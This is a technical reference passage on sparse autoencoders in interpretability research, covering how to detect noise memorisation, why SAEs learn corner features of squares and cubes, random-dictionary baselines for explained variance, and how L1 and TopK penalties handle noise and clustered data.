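The error and the penalty should be plotted separately because memorisation can lower the error on training samples while raising the penalty. In the earlier example of 1,000 stored noise samples, setting λ = 16 makes the best activation 16 − λ/2 = 8. The squared error on the training samples is then 64 and the penalty is 128, for a total loss of 192. On new samples every latent is off, so the error is 256 and the penalty is zero. The gap between training and new samples is therefore 192 in the error but only 64 in the total loss (calculated for this reference).

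Measuring a small gap between training and test loss requires a large test set. The squared length of a noise vector in 256 dimensions varies by about 9 per cent from sample to sample, so an average over 10,000 test samples has a standard error of 0.09 per cent, which is too large for measuring a gap of 0.2 per cent. With 100,000 samples, the standard error falls to 0.03 per cent (calculated for this reference).

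### Two checks that need the true noise

On toy data the experimenter knows the noise in every sample, so they can test more directly whether the SAE has fitted it. The first check compares the training error with the noise floor, V. If the error is well below V, the SAE has fitted noise.

A correct dictionary also ends up slightly below the floor, because its active latents fit the noise along their directions. With 5 active latents in 256 dimensions, this is about 2 per cent of the noise. In the 2022 data with added noise of σ = 0.025, the floor is 0.16 and a correct dictionary would reach about 0.157. A training error of 0.144 would suggest memorisation. An error above the floor does not rule out memorisation, because missed features may add as much error as fitting the noise removes.

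The second check avoids this problem. It compares the reconstruction with the noise-free signal, x − ε, which the SAE never received. Call the average squared error against this signal C, and the ordinary error against x simply E. Since x is the clean signal plus ε, expanding the square gives

share of noise copied = (V + C − E) / 2V

This share is the average overlap between the reconstruction and the sample's own noise, as a fraction of V. For a latent that averages r samples, C is V/r on both training and new samples. The share is therefore 1/r on training samples and zero on new ones. The table gives the expected shares for four SAEs in 256 dimensions (calculated for this reference).

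| SAE | Training samples | New samples |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per training sample | 1 | 0 |
| Ten training samples per latent | 0.1 | 0 |
| Correct dictionary, 5 active latents, plentiful data | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Two latents per axis, which copy every input | 1 | 1 |

The SAE in the last row has zero training error and zero test error, so only comparing its output with the clean signal shows that it reproduces the noise.

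### Checking one latent at a time

Since the average loss can hide a few hundred memorised latents, each latent needs its own test. The simplest is to count how often it fires on each set. If its true rate has not changed, a latent that fired on 10 training samples should fire about 10 times in a test set of the same size, and the probability that it never fires is 0.005 per cent. For a latent that fired on 3 training samples, that probability is 5 per cent, which would produce many false alarms in a dictionary with thousands of latents, so latents that rare need a larger test set.

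A latent that does fire on new data may still be useless there. To find out, the experimenter switches it off and measures how much the test error rises. If its activation is z, its direction d and the remaining error vector e = x − x̂, the squared error rises by

z² + 2z(d · e)

while an L1 penalty falls by λz. The latent earns its place if the rise is larger on average over the new samples that activate it. A latent that passes on the training samples and fails on new ones is a sample-specific false positive. In a TopK SAE, the experimenter has to leave the freed place empty, or the next-largest latent will take over part of the work.

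This test misses some kinds of memorisation. For example, a latent that averages ten samples from one cluster contains the cluster's centre as well as leftover noise, so switching it off raises the loss a great deal. The clean-signal check would show the noise.

### When one pass over the data makes the gap vanish

Many SAE training runs use each sample only once. The loss on each new batch, measured before the weights are updated, is then a test loss, because the SAE has never seen those samples. The training and test curves will therefore match regardless of what the latents have learned.

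An autoencoder has little opportunity to memorise noise in a run that never repeats a sample. A latent that fits the noise in one sample does not reduce the loss on later samples, and training on those samples moves it away from that fit. A standard *SynthSAEBench* run uses 200 million samples, or about 49,000 per latent. At that ratio, the predicted gap between training and test loss is 0.004 per cent of the noise variance, even if the training error is measured afterwards on old samples. Studying memorisation therefore requires reusing a small dataset. Text complicates this, because a passage that occurs in many documents is repeated even in a single pass.

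The large datasets were partly a response to overfitting. Bricken and colleagues first tried standard dictionary-learning methods and ran into "significant issues with overfitting". They said they chose SAEs partly because SAEs scale easily to very large datasets, and they found that more data made the features subjectively sharper. Their 8 billion samples came to about 2 million per latent for the dictionary they studied most closely, which had 4,096 latents, and 61,000 per latent for the largest. With that many samples per latent, the predicted gap is at most 0.003 per cent of the noise variance (calculated for this reference).

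With this much data, sample-specific false positives almost disappear, at least among latents that fire reasonably often. Distribution-level false positives, such as a latent that points at a corner of a square, can occur even when training and test loss match. Bricken and colleagues noted that in most of machine learning a quantity like the test loss shows whether a method works. They spent quite some time looking for an equivalent for SAEs and found nothing satisfactory.

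## Why points in a square or cube produce corner features

Points spread evenly over a square have two independent coordinates, but an SAE trained on them tends to learn four latents that point toward the corners. These latents are distribution-level false positives, and the L1 penalty is enough to produce them.

### The cost of axes and of diagonals

In this example, both coordinates of the square run from −1 to 1, and the decoder's constant c is zero. (A square from 0 to 1 gives the same result if c can move to its centre.) Four latents can point both ways along each axis, or they can point at the four corners. Both dictionaries reconstruct every point exactly, so at a small λ the one with the smaller sum of activations has the lower loss. The values below are calculated for this reference unless a source is named.

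With latents along the axes, the point (x₁, x₂) needs activations of |x₁| and |x₂|. Each averages 1/2, so the average cost is 1.

With latents along the diagonals, the activations are |x₁ + x₂|/√2 and |x₁ − x₂|/√2. One of the two numerators equals the sum of |x₁| and |x₂|, and the other equals the difference between them. Together they make twice the larger coordinate, so

diagonal cost = √2 × max(|x₁|, |x₂|)

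The larger of two independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1 is below t with probability t², so its average is 2/3. The average diagonal penalty is therefore √2 × 2/3, or about 0.943.

Diagonal latents lower the L1 norm of the activations by about 6 per cent on average, but the difference varies from point to point. At (0.8, 0.6), the norm is 1.4 with axis latents and 1.13 with diagonal latents. At (0.8, 0), it is 0.8 with axis latents and 1.13 with diagonal latents. Diagonal latents give a lower norm for the 59 per cent of points whose smaller coordinate is more than 0.41 times the larger one.

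Orientations in between don't offer a better compromise. If all four latents turn by an angle θ from the axes, the average cost is

(2/3) cos θ + 1/(3 cos θ), for θ between 0 and 45 degrees

This falls steadily from 1 to 0.943, so the penalty is highest for the axes and lowest for the diagonals. Shrinkage doesn't change this order, because when each activation is chosen to minimize the standard loss, the diagonals still have the lower loss at every λ up to 2, where axis latents would never activate.

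TopK also favors diagonal latents, but through reconstruction error. With k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct every point exactly, so neither is favored. With k = 1, the average squared error is 1/6 for axis latents and 1/12 for diagonal latents.

### The 2024 experiment

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a 2024 post by Evan Anders and three colleagues, includes an experiment on such a square. The data have four features, split into the groups {x₁, x₂} and {y₁, y₂}. Each sample contains exactly one feature from each group, just as an object has one colour and one shape, and all four combinations are equally likely.

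The team trained a small network to compress these four numbers into two and restore them. The network stored x₁ and x₂ as opposite directions on one line, and y₁ and y₂ likewise on a perpendicular line. The team then trained SAEs on the two compressed numbers. In their second dataset, both strengths were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the compressed points filled a square evenly, with the true features along its axes.

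Each SAE had an L1 penalty and was trained on 128 million samples, so memorisation does not explain the result. The team tried five learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.003, and five penalty coefficients, from 0.01 to 1, and compared repeated runs at the same settings. Almost all the SAEs learned the diagonals. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low penalty found true features, but other runs at the same settings found diagonals and reached a lower loss. This matches the calculation above, in which the loss itself favours the corners.

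The team's first dataset gave both features in a sample the same strength A, so every point lay on one of the two diagonals. The sparsity penalty for such a point is √2A with a diagonal latent and 2A with axis latents, a reduction of 29 per cent. In the second dataset the reduction is only 6 per cent, yet the five runs that the team showed in detail found the diagonals less cleanly in the first, which the team called strange. The loss therefore explains which directions training tends towards, but not how reliably it reaches them. Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the experiment, commented that the SAEs were failing to reach the best solution even by their own training objective, and suspected that having so few parameters trapped them in local minima.

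Till had also proposed fixing this with an extra penalty on latents that are not perpendicular to one another. The team tried two versions, and neither helped. Four latents at right angles have the same cosines with one another whether they lie along the axes or the diagonals, so a penalty on those cosines cannot favour either arrangement. The version that used absolute cosines sometimes made things worse by trapping two latents in the same direction. A trapped latent has absolute cosines of 1, 0 and 0 with the other three, which add up to 1, but to reach the empty direction it has to pass through a position where they add up to about 2.1.

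### Samples with a single feature

The team also tested whether SAEs would find the true features if these often appeared alone, using a dataset in which 75 per cent of samples contained one feature and 25 per cent contained a pair. Some of the lowest-loss SAEs now included true features, whereas none had when every sample was a pair. But some still learned combinations, and this showed no clear trend with the learning rate or the penalty.

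The L1 argument predicts a larger improvement than this. A lone feature of strength a has an L1 penalty of a with an axis latent but √2a with diagonal latents, because it needs two of them. With 75 per cent lone features, the average penalty is 0.625 for the axes and 0.766 for the diagonals. The axes have the lower average whenever lone features make up more than about 22 per cent of samples. The L1 penalty is therefore unlikely to explain the diagonals that survived at 75 per cent, at least when the penalty is small. Till's suspicion about local minima fits this dataset better.

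Suppose each coordinate is independently zero on some samples and uniform between −1 and 1 on the rest. By the same arithmetic, the diagonals give a lower sparsity penalty than the axes only if each coordinate is active on more than 88 per cent of samples. Sparse features are active far less often. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), an SAE perfectly learned four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions when they fired independently, one on 25 per cent of samples and the others on 5 per cent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise found no mixing between uncorrelated features that were each active on 40 per cent of samples. The coordinates of a square are also uncorrelated, but an SAE mixes them because both are almost always active.

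*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual explanation for combined latents, which is that an SAE learns "red triangle" so that it can use one active latent instead of two. That fits the team's first dataset but not the filled square, where a typical point needs two active latents with either dictionary and the corner dictionary only makes the sum of their activations smaller.

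### Principal components do not explain the corners

A commenter on the 2024 post argued that an SAE will naturally find the diagonals because they are the principal components of both datasets, meaning the directions in which the points vary most. Anders accepted the explanation.

Greatest variance cannot explain the corner features of a uniform square, because the variance is the same in every direction. Nguyen and Regev (2006) work out the general case in *Learning a Parallelepiped*. If x is drawn uniformly from a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1 and w is any unit vector, the average of (w · x)² is 1/3. The first dataset's points all lie on the two diagonals, but its variance is also equal in every direction because the diagonals are equally common.

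The commenter's other argument was that diagonal latents need activations of only √2A instead of 2A. This is the L1 argument, which doesn't depend on principal components. Anders also suggested that an SAE might learn the average of the points in each quadrant, which does lie on the diagonal. TopK does nearly this with k = 1, where each latent has to represent a whole quadrant.

### Whether the points reveal the axes

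Another commenter thought it unreasonable to expect the SAE to find the axes. The commenter argued that the team could have generated the same points from a different pair of perpendicular directions, so the data contained no information about which pair the team had used. The commenter suggested plotting the points to check.

For the filled square, such a plot shows four straight edges parallel to the true directions. The two strengths are independent only along these axes. The diagonals can also generate the square, but their strengths would have to depend on each other. At a corner, for instance, one diagonal strength is at its maximum of √2 and the other has to be 0.

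Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods that use this fact. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces ICA with the same square. Mixing the two coordinates turns the square into a parallelogram, whose edges give the directions of the mixture. The paper also shows that the commenter would be right if both strengths were Gaussian with equal variance, because no method could then recover the original directions.

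In practice ICA doesn't look for edges. The sum of two independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than either variable alone, so the method looks for projections that are as far from Gaussian as possible. Nguyen and Regev did this with the fourth power of the projection. For a cube in any number of dimensions, they show that

average of (w · x)⁴ = 1/3 − (2/15)(w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + …)

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the components of w along the cube's axes. In a square, this is 1/5 along an axis and 4/15 along a diagonal. They prove that the axes are the only local minima, so a search that moves downhill cannot settle on a corner. It runs as follows:

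1. Start with a random direction w.
2. Estimate from the samples how the average fourth power changes as w turns.
3. Take a step downhill and rescale w to length one.
4. Repeat until the average stops falling.

With a suitable step size and exact averages, each round cubes the components of w and then rescales it. If w starts at (0.8, 0.6), the ratio between its components grows from 1.33 to 2.4 after one round, 13 after two and about 2,400 after three, by which time w is almost exactly on an axis.

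Nguyen and Regev developed the method to break digital signatures. In the schemes they attacked, each signature leaks a point from a skewed cube whose edges are the secret key. They rescaled the points to turn the skewed cube into an ordinary one, then ran the search. On the NTRUSign scheme, with 502 dimensions, they recovered the key from 90,000 signatures after about 400 random starts. With 80,000 signatures, all 5,000 starts failed. With enough samples, the search can therefore find a cube's axes in practice, even in hundreds of dimensions.

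L1 and ICA select different directions in a square because they favor different shapes of projection. When all directions have the same variance, the L1 penalty is lowest for projections with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Projections of a square onto its axes are flat, while those onto its diagonals have a triangular peak, so L1 selects the diagonals. ICA selects the axes because a flat distribution is further from a Gaussian than a triangular one. For sparse features, the two methods select the same directions, because a feature that is usually absent has a projection that is both sharply peaked and far from Gaussian. Saito and Bénichou's *The Spike Process* uses a uniform square to show that the rotation that makes coordinates sparsest can be quite different from the one that makes them independent.

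### Whether this is a failure of the SAE

The commenter who doubted that the points contain information about the axes considered the result a success, because the SAE had learned four directions that describe all the data and had missed no feature. This seems right for the first dataset, because its points lie on the diagonals and describing them in terms of single pairs is simpler than the team's description. Anders later agreed that the real features of that dataset were not the ones he had claimed.

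For the second dataset, he maintained that a different set of features is a problem even if it describes the data equally well. In the toy model, adding and subtracting the diagonals recovers the axes. But in a language model, the latents might represent "the" in context A, "the" in context B and "the" in context C, and he did not know how anyone would recover a feature for "the" alone from these.

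Both views are right, but they answer different questions. The SAE succeeded as an optimiser, since it found the exact description with the lower loss of the two. It is also unfair to criticise it for missing features that are always active, because the method assumes features are mostly absent. ICA finds the axes because its assumption of independent, non-Gaussian coordinates happens to hold. But an experimenter who took the four corner latents for four separate causes in the data would be wrong. The SAE's output doesn't show that its sparsity assumption has failed, because the corner latents are as clean and consistent as correct ones would be.

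### From the square to the cube

The team left open what would happen with more than two groups of features. With d groups stored in the same way, the points would fill a d-dimensional cube.

Latents along the axes then cost |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_d|, which averages d/2. For corner latents, let t be the point's largest absolute coordinate. The point lies inside a smaller cube that extends from −t to t, so it is a weighted average of that cube's corners. Each of those corners is t√d from the origin, and the weights add up to 1, so the activations add up to t√d:

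corner cost = √d × (largest absolute coordinate)

The smallest total activation that can reconstruct a point from corner latents is √d times the point's largest coordinate in absolute value, because an activation of z changes each coordinate by only z/√d. The largest of d uniform numbers between 0 and 1 averages d/(d + 1), so this minimum averages 2.9 in 10 dimensions and 9.9 in 100. With axis latents, the total activation averages 5 and 50.

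These reductions assume the best possible activations, which an ordinary SAE can't compute in more than two dimensions because its encoder is only one linear step and a ReLU. To reconstruct the whole cube exactly, its latents must form opposite pairs so that the bends in their ReLUs cancel, and the sparsity penalty is then at least about 0.46d. Corner latents still give the lowest penalty, since they reach this limit, but the reduction relative to axis latents drops from 42 or 80 per cent to 7 or 8 per cent.

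| Dimensions | Axes | Corners, ordinary encoder | Corners, best activations | Number of corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 50 | 46 | 9.9 | about 10³⁰ |

The L1 penalty also doesn't push the ordinary encoder to leave surplus latents unused. In 10 dimensions, the penalty is 4.6 both with 24 well-chosen corner latents and with all 1,024 corners used equally, although 12 latents are active at once in the first case and 512 in the second.

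Corners have a much larger advantage with TopK and a small k. The corner nearest to a random point in a high-dimensional cube has a cosine of about √3/2, or 0.87, with that point, so one active corner latent captures about 75 per cent of the squared length, however many dimensions there are. The nearest axis has a cosine of about √(3/d) in d dimensions, so one axis latent captures only 3 per cent when d is 100. The TopK encoder can find the nearest corner by comparing projections.

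### How many corners a dictionary can hold

A d-dimensional cube has 2ᵈ corners, so a dictionary with 16,384 latents can cover all of them only up to 14 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, it could cover only a tiny fraction of the corners, and most points would have no latent near their own corner.

Directions that point diagonally between two axes, such as (1, 1, 0, 0, …)/√2, stay few enough to include in a dictionary at higher dimensions. There are 2d(d − 1) of them, which is 180 in 10 dimensions and 19,800 in 100. With a dictionary of all these pair diagonals, the smallest possible sum of activations averages about 3.5 in 10 dimensions and 35 in 100, which is 29 per cent less than with the axes.

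An ordinary encoder can use a smaller set of only 2d latents if it divides the coordinates into fixed pairs and treats each pair as a separate square. This lowers the loss by 6 per cent. Every way of pairing the coordinates gives the same loss, so different training runs could learn different pairs.

An SAE in 100 dimensions is unlikely to learn pair diagonals. With one active latent, the best of the 19,800 pair diagonals has a cosine of about 0.24 with a random point in the cube, while the best of 19,800 random directions has a cosine of about 0.39. A dictionary of that size gains more from covering many directions than from following the shape of the cube, much as random directions can fit noise. Corner features in the strict sense are therefore a low-dimensional effect. They could still matter in a large layer if a handful of its dimensions are almost always active, because a dictionary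 can include a latent for every corner of a small cube.

### Why the count follows the size of the dictionary

The table shows how the solution keeps changing, even in the square, when the dictionary grows beyond four corner latents. Explained variance is for TopK with k = 1, and the L1 cost assumes exact reconstruction with the best activations. The larger dictionaries have evenly spaced latents, starting from an axis.

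| Latents | Explained variance, one active latent | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4, along the axes | 75.0% | 1.000 |
| 4, at the corners | 87.5% | 0.943 |
| 8 | 95.7% | 0.805 |
| 16 | 98.8% | 0.775 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.765 |

As an SAE gains latents, each one covers a narrower wedge of the square and reconstructs the points there more accurately. No latent has to die or duplicate another, so an SAE with 16 latents can have 16 live latents, all pointing in different directions. If the experimenter decided beforehand that the square has four features, the positive and negative directions of each axis, at least 12 of the 16 latents are false positives. With 100 latents, at least 96 would be.

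An L1 SAE can benefit less from the extra latents than a TopK SAE. At exact reconstruction, its encoder cannot reduce the L1 term for the square below 0.943, so more than four latents can lower its loss only with some reconstruction error. The number of latents it would keep alive therefore depends on λ and on training, and has to be found by experiment. The 2024 team did not report such an experiment on the square, although Anders mentioned preliminary results in which larger dictionaries were less likely to get stuck.

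Test loss does not reveal any of these latents. The figures in the table are averages over the whole square, so with enough training points they also apply to points the SAE has never seen. A researcher who chose the dictionary size by test loss would always pick the largest dictionary. The loss curve also has no break at two or four latents, since doubling the dictionary from 4 corner latents to 8 divides the TopK error by 2.9, and doubling it again divides the error by 3.5.

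## How large dictionaries fit Gaussian noise and clusters

Isotropic Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so no direction describes it better than any other. A large dictionary can still reconstruct much of it, because a few of the dictionary's thousands of latents will happen to point roughly towards any given input. The figures in this section are approximate calculations made for this report unless the text names a source.

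### How much noise random latents explain

Take an input x of length one and a dictionary of m random directions in n dimensions. A TopK SAE keeps the k latents whose directions have the largest cosines with x. Let c be the average of those k cosines.

Each chosen direction has a component of length c along x and a remainder perpendicular to x. The remainders point in random directions, so they are nearly perpendicular to one another. If all k latents have the same activation z, their components along x add up to kcz, and their remainders add up to a stray vector with a squared length of about kz²(1 − c²). The squared error is therefore

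error = (1 − kcz)² + kz²(1 − c²)

This is smallest at z = c/(1 + (k − 1)c²), which gives

explained variance ≈ kc² / (1 + (k − 1)c²)

With 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions and k = 20, the 20 largest cosines between the latents and an input average about 0.28. The formula gives an explained fraction of 1.56/2.48, or about 0.63. Twenty fixed perpendicular directions would explain only 20 per cent of isotropic noise in 100 dimensions. The rest of the 63 per cent comes from choosing a different 20 latents for each input.

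The dictionary in this example wasn't trained on any data, so it does equally well on every new sample, and a test loss wouldn't reveal a problem. The derivation also holds when x isn't noise, because a random direction's cosine with a fixed input has the same distribution whatever the input is. A random dictionary of this size therefore explains about 63 per cent of any dataset in 100 dimensions. The only difference with isotropic noise is that training can hardly improve on random directions.

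*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* starts training from uniformly random directions and notes that an infinitely wide TopK SAE would already be optimal at that point. It also notes that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly while having no structure of interest. Real dictionaries are far from infinitely wide. With k = 1 in 100 dimensions, even a typical cosine of 0.9 between an input and its closest latent would take about 10³⁷ random latents. With k = 20, however, 3,200 latents already explain most of the variance.

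### Comparison with the SAEs that recovered almost nothing

The numbers in this example match the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, in which three SAE architectures explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. A random dictionary would explain 63 per cent on the same data, or about 68 per cent if the 20 activations were refitted to each input. Explaining 67 per cent of the variance in that setting is therefore no evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

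The three SAEs could still have learned something, because many dictionaries could give the same score, including one full of blends of true features that each fall just short of the match threshold. Freezing a random dictionary and training only the encoder on the same synthetic data would give a measurement instead of an estimate. Comparing the latents' final directions with their starting ones would show how far training moved them.

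The explained variance falls sharply as the number of dimensions grows. With 4,096 random latents and k = 25, the formula gives 44 per cent in 256 dimensions, 21 per cent in 768 and 12 per cent in 1,536. Researchers who compare explained variance across layers of different widths should therefore calculate this baseline for each layer.

### Choosing latents one after another

A Matching Pursuit SAE can fit noise even better because it chooses its latents one at a time, so each new latent can correct the unwanted component that the earlier ones added.

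If the best latent has a cosine of c₁ with the current remainder, subtracting its projection leaves a share 1 − c₁² of the squared length. After k steps,

explained variance ≈ 1 − (1 − c₁²)ᵏ

For 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, c₁ is about 0.35. Each step removes about 12 per cent of the remaining variance, so 20 steps leave about 7 per cent, for an explained variance of 0.93. This is slightly too high, because the formula treats each remainder as a fresh random input even though the first few steps have already used the best-fitting latents. A more cautious estimate is roughly 0.9.

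Twenty active latents from the same random dictionary explain 63 per cent of the noise when encoded in one pass and about 90 per cent when encoded in sequence. This supports the earlier explanation of why Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct data well but recover features poorly in *SynthSAEBench*. Comparing the two kinds of encoder therefore requires a separate noise baseline for each.

### The part of the loss that more latents hardly reduce

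The OpenAI team trained SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian data in 768 dimensions. The error fell as a power law in the number of latents, with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations of similar dimension from GPT-2 small. Doubling the number of latents therefore removes about 3 per cent of the error on noise and 16 per cent on the language model's activations.

The formula for random latents gives nearly the same slope. With k = 32 in 768 dimensions, the unexplained share falls from 0.79 with 2,048 latents to 0.63 with 131,072, an exponent of about −0.055. The slow improvement on noise is therefore about what chance would produce. An experimenter can measure this exponent on toy data without knowing any of the features, and a value this close to zero suggests that the extra latents are only covering more directions.

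The team ran the noise experiment to explain why the error on real activations fitted a power law much better when they added an irreducible loss, a constant that remains however many latents the SAE has. They had not expected this constant, because a large enough SAE can reconstruct anything. In their formula for GPT-4, it is about 20 per cent of the variance for k = 32 and 16 per cent for k = 512.

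"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" suggests that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, with pure noise at the extreme. With an exponent of −0.04, making the dictionary 64 times larger reduces the error on the noise by only 15 per cent, so that part of the loss would look constant over the range of a typical experiment. The team said they did not fully understand the constant, and its cause can't be determined from the curve. Features that are active on most inputs, or an encoder that chooses the wrong latents, might leave a similar remainder, so the 20 per cent should not be read as a measurement of noise in GPT-4.

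### Twelve clusters and 500 surplus latents

Clustered data combines noise with a few real features. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) treats the cluster means as the dictionary that an autoencoder should recover, which supports counting one feature per cluster.

In the earlier example, the twelve centres are perpendicular to one another and 16 units from the origin, and the noise has σ = 1 in 256 dimensions. With the SAE's constant c fixed at the mean of the data, twelve correct latents explain 48 per cent of the variance. We then add 500 surplus latents in random directions perpendicular to the centres, so that only noise can activate them.

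With k = 2, each sample uses its cluster's latent and the surplus latent that best fits its noise. The largest of 500 noise projections is typically about 3, and using that latent lowers the squared error by the square of the projection, about 9.4 on average. The total variance is 491, so the 500 false positives together raise explained variance by about 2 percentage points. Losing one cluster's latent would lower it by 4 points.

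The loss therefore falls so little that a researcher could easily overlook the change, even though the dictionary has gone from 12 correct latents to 98 per cent false positives. The improvement is the same on new samples. A larger k lowers the loss further, and almost all the extra activations come from false positives:

| k | Explained variance | Share of activations from false positives |
|---|---|---|
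| 1 | 48% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 52% | 75% |
| 8 | 56% | 88% |
| 32 | 65% | 97% |

The first row assumes that the surplus latents stay unused when k = 1, but they can come into use during training. The 512 latents can spread across the clusters, with about 43 for each. Within a cluster, each latent tilts about 8 degrees away from the centre, towards a different noise direction, and each sample activates the latent that best matches it. This raises explained variance by about 1 percentage point.

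These latents have a cosine of 0.99 with a true centre, so the scoring protocol would count 500 duplicates and no false positives. Each one fires on about 1/43 of the points in its cluster, so it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02. The same surplus capacity can therefore appear as false positives or as duplicates, depending on k, so experimenters should report both counts.

### The noise threshold set by an L1 penalty

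An L1 penalty can keep the surplus latents off. As the background section showed, a latent is worth activating only if its projection exceeds λ/2. The largest of m noise projections is rarely much above σ√(2 ln m), so the penalty needed to silence most of the noise is

λ ≈ 2σ√(2 ln m)

For 500 surplus latents and σ = 1, λ is about 7, which keeps a latent off when its projection is below 3.5. Without a threshold, about 250 of the 500 latents would activate on any given sample. At λ = 7, only about one sample in ten activates any of them, and together they lower the total loss by less than 0.01 per cent. With so small a reduction, training does almost nothing to keep them pointing at noise.

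Each of these 500 latents would still fire about once in 4,700 samples, so a count of live latents could include all 500 as false positives, even though together they produce less than a tenth of all activations. Keeping all 500 off throughout a million samples would require a λ of about 12.

The penalty also shrinks the activations of the correct latents from about 15 to about 12. This adds 12 to the squared error, or 2.5 per cent of the total variance, which is more than the false positives reduced the error at k = 2. A researcher who chose between the two SAEs by reconstruction error would therefore pick the one with 500 false positives.

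A λ large enough to suppress the noise also removes weak features. In the 2022 toy data with added noise of σ = 0.025, suppressing the noise for 512 latents takes a λ of about 0.18, which removes activations below 0.09, or 9 per cent of them. This λ is slightly above the range of 0.015 to 0.15 in which the Conjecture researchers found good recovery without noise. Even with moderate noise, there may therefore be no λ that suppresses the noise without losing weak features.

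The threshold rises slowly with dictionary size. It is 16 per cent higher with 4,096 latents than with 512, and would be only 63 per cent higher with 16 million. Larger dictionaries therefore need a heavier penalty because of noise, but the increase they need is much smaller than the eightfold increase that the averaging in the 2022 code produced.

A fixed penalty for each active latent, whatever the size of its activation, would avoid the shrinkage. Using a latent is then worthwhile when its squared projection exceeds the penalty. A penalty of 2σ² ln m suppresses the noise and leaves the remaining activations at full strength, although features weaker than σ√(2 ln m) are still lost. JumpReLU SAEs can behave this way because their thresholds don't shrink the activations that pass.

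### The nearest published experiment

No one appears to have published a run of the dozen-cluster test proposed in 2022. *SAEs you can see*, a blog post, describes a similar experiment with three to five clusters of points in the plane. It first maps the points into a space with many more dimensions, because an SAE applied directly to two coordinates can do little more than read off a linear direction. The mapping adds its own structure to the data, so the result would not settle what SAEs do with plain Gaussian clusters.

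The closest match is an appendix by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Their data had two clusters in 100 dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with noise of σ = 1 and centres 2 units from the origin. The intended answer was two latents, one pointing at each centre. They compared it with an SAE of 1,000 latents in three steps:

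1. They trained SAEs with only two latents. For λ between 1 and 3, these approximately learned the two centres. Above that range they often stopped activating, and below it both latents were active on almost every sample.
2. They calculated the lowest loss that the two-latent solution could reach at each λ, using 100,000 samples.
3. They built an SAE with 1,000 latents without training it. Its directions were random draws from the same two clusters, all latents had the same threshold, and the researchers adjusted only the scale of the encoder weights for each λ.

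The untrained SAE had a lower loss than the best two-latent solution at every λ the researchers considered, up to about 7, where the two-latent solution fired on fewer than 2 per cent of samples. The untrained SAE's 1,000 latents had not been fitted to a training set, so more data could not reverse the result. SAEs with many latents that the researchers then trained on the same data also learned solutions with many active latents across the range of λ.

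This is direct evidence that SAE training can favor many latents even when the data has only two clusters, and that more data does not help. The noise threshold suggests that no penalty worked because any penalty large enough to remove the noise latents removes the clusters first. With 1,000 latents, removing the noise latents takes a λ of about 7.4. The typical activation for a cluster is only 2, so a λ of 4 already switches off about half of the correct activations.

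The result does not directly apply to well-separated clusters. In the two-cluster data, noise makes up 96 per cent of the variance, but a classifier could separate the clusters with more than 95 per cent accuracy. In the twelve-cluster example, the centres are about 15 units from the mean, so a λ between about 7 and 25 would suppress most noise projections and keep the clusters. The reader who proposed the test in 2022 did not say how far apart the dozen Gaussians should be, but this distance may determine the outcome. Running the test at several distances, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 times σ, would show whether it does.

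Even at large distances, an L1 penalty may not prevent an SAE from splitting clusters. Tilting a latent towards a sample's noise slightly increases the sample's projection onto it, which lowers the loss at any λ that leaves the latent on. An ordinary encoder limits this gain because it can't give one latent a large activation while keeping its 42 close neighbours at zero. Measuring how much splitting remains would take an experiment.

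### Why TopK spends its surplus on noise

TopK has no penalty to set such a threshold, so activating one more latent with a positive projection lowers the squared error with nothing to offset the gain. When k exceeds the number of real features in a sample, training therefore uses the surplus latents to fit noise. The OpenAI team listed the fixed k as a limitation of their method and said that constraining the average number of active latents would be better. BatchTopK does this, but its average is also fixed, so it can still activate more latents than there are real features.

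A TopK SAE can occasionally have fewer than k active latents, because many apply a ReLU after choosing the k largest values, which sets any negative ones to zero. According to the OpenAI team, the k largest values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of k. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that the k-th largest value is often negative once k is large. Experimenters should therefore measure L0 after the ReLU instead of assuming it equals k.

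Huang and colleagues also measured the effect of k in TopK SAEs trained on a layer of GPT-2. They used three dictionary sizes and three values of k, with three seeds for each combination. They then paraphrased texts that activated a latent and checked whether the same latent was still active. Rare latents stayed active 65 per cent of the time at k = 32, 59 per cent at k = 64 and 50 per cent at k = 128. Dictionary size changed this rate by only about 2 percentage points.

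Reconstruction improved over the same range, with the error in the largest dictionary falling from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose from 32 to 128. At high k, the last latent included and the first one left out often had nearly equal values, so a small change in wording could swap them. If noise filled some of the k places, those latents would be easily swapped, because the largest noise projections are close in value. But weak real features would be too, and some rare latents may track the exact wording, which a paraphrase is meant to change. Better reconstruction can therefore come with less reliable latents, but the study doesn't establish that the unreliable ones represent noise.

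### Dead latents as a warning

In the cluster test, 500 dead latents would be the ideal result, because they would show that the dictionary is much larger than the data require. Training methods that revive dead latents remove this evidence.

The auxiliary loss in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* applies to latents that have not fired for about 10 million tokens. It typically trains 512 of them at a time on the error left by the live latents, with a weight of 1/32 in the total loss.

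On the twelve clusters, once the dictionary has learned the correct latents, the remaining error is only noise. If k is above 1, the revived latents can then fill the extra active slots and count as live.

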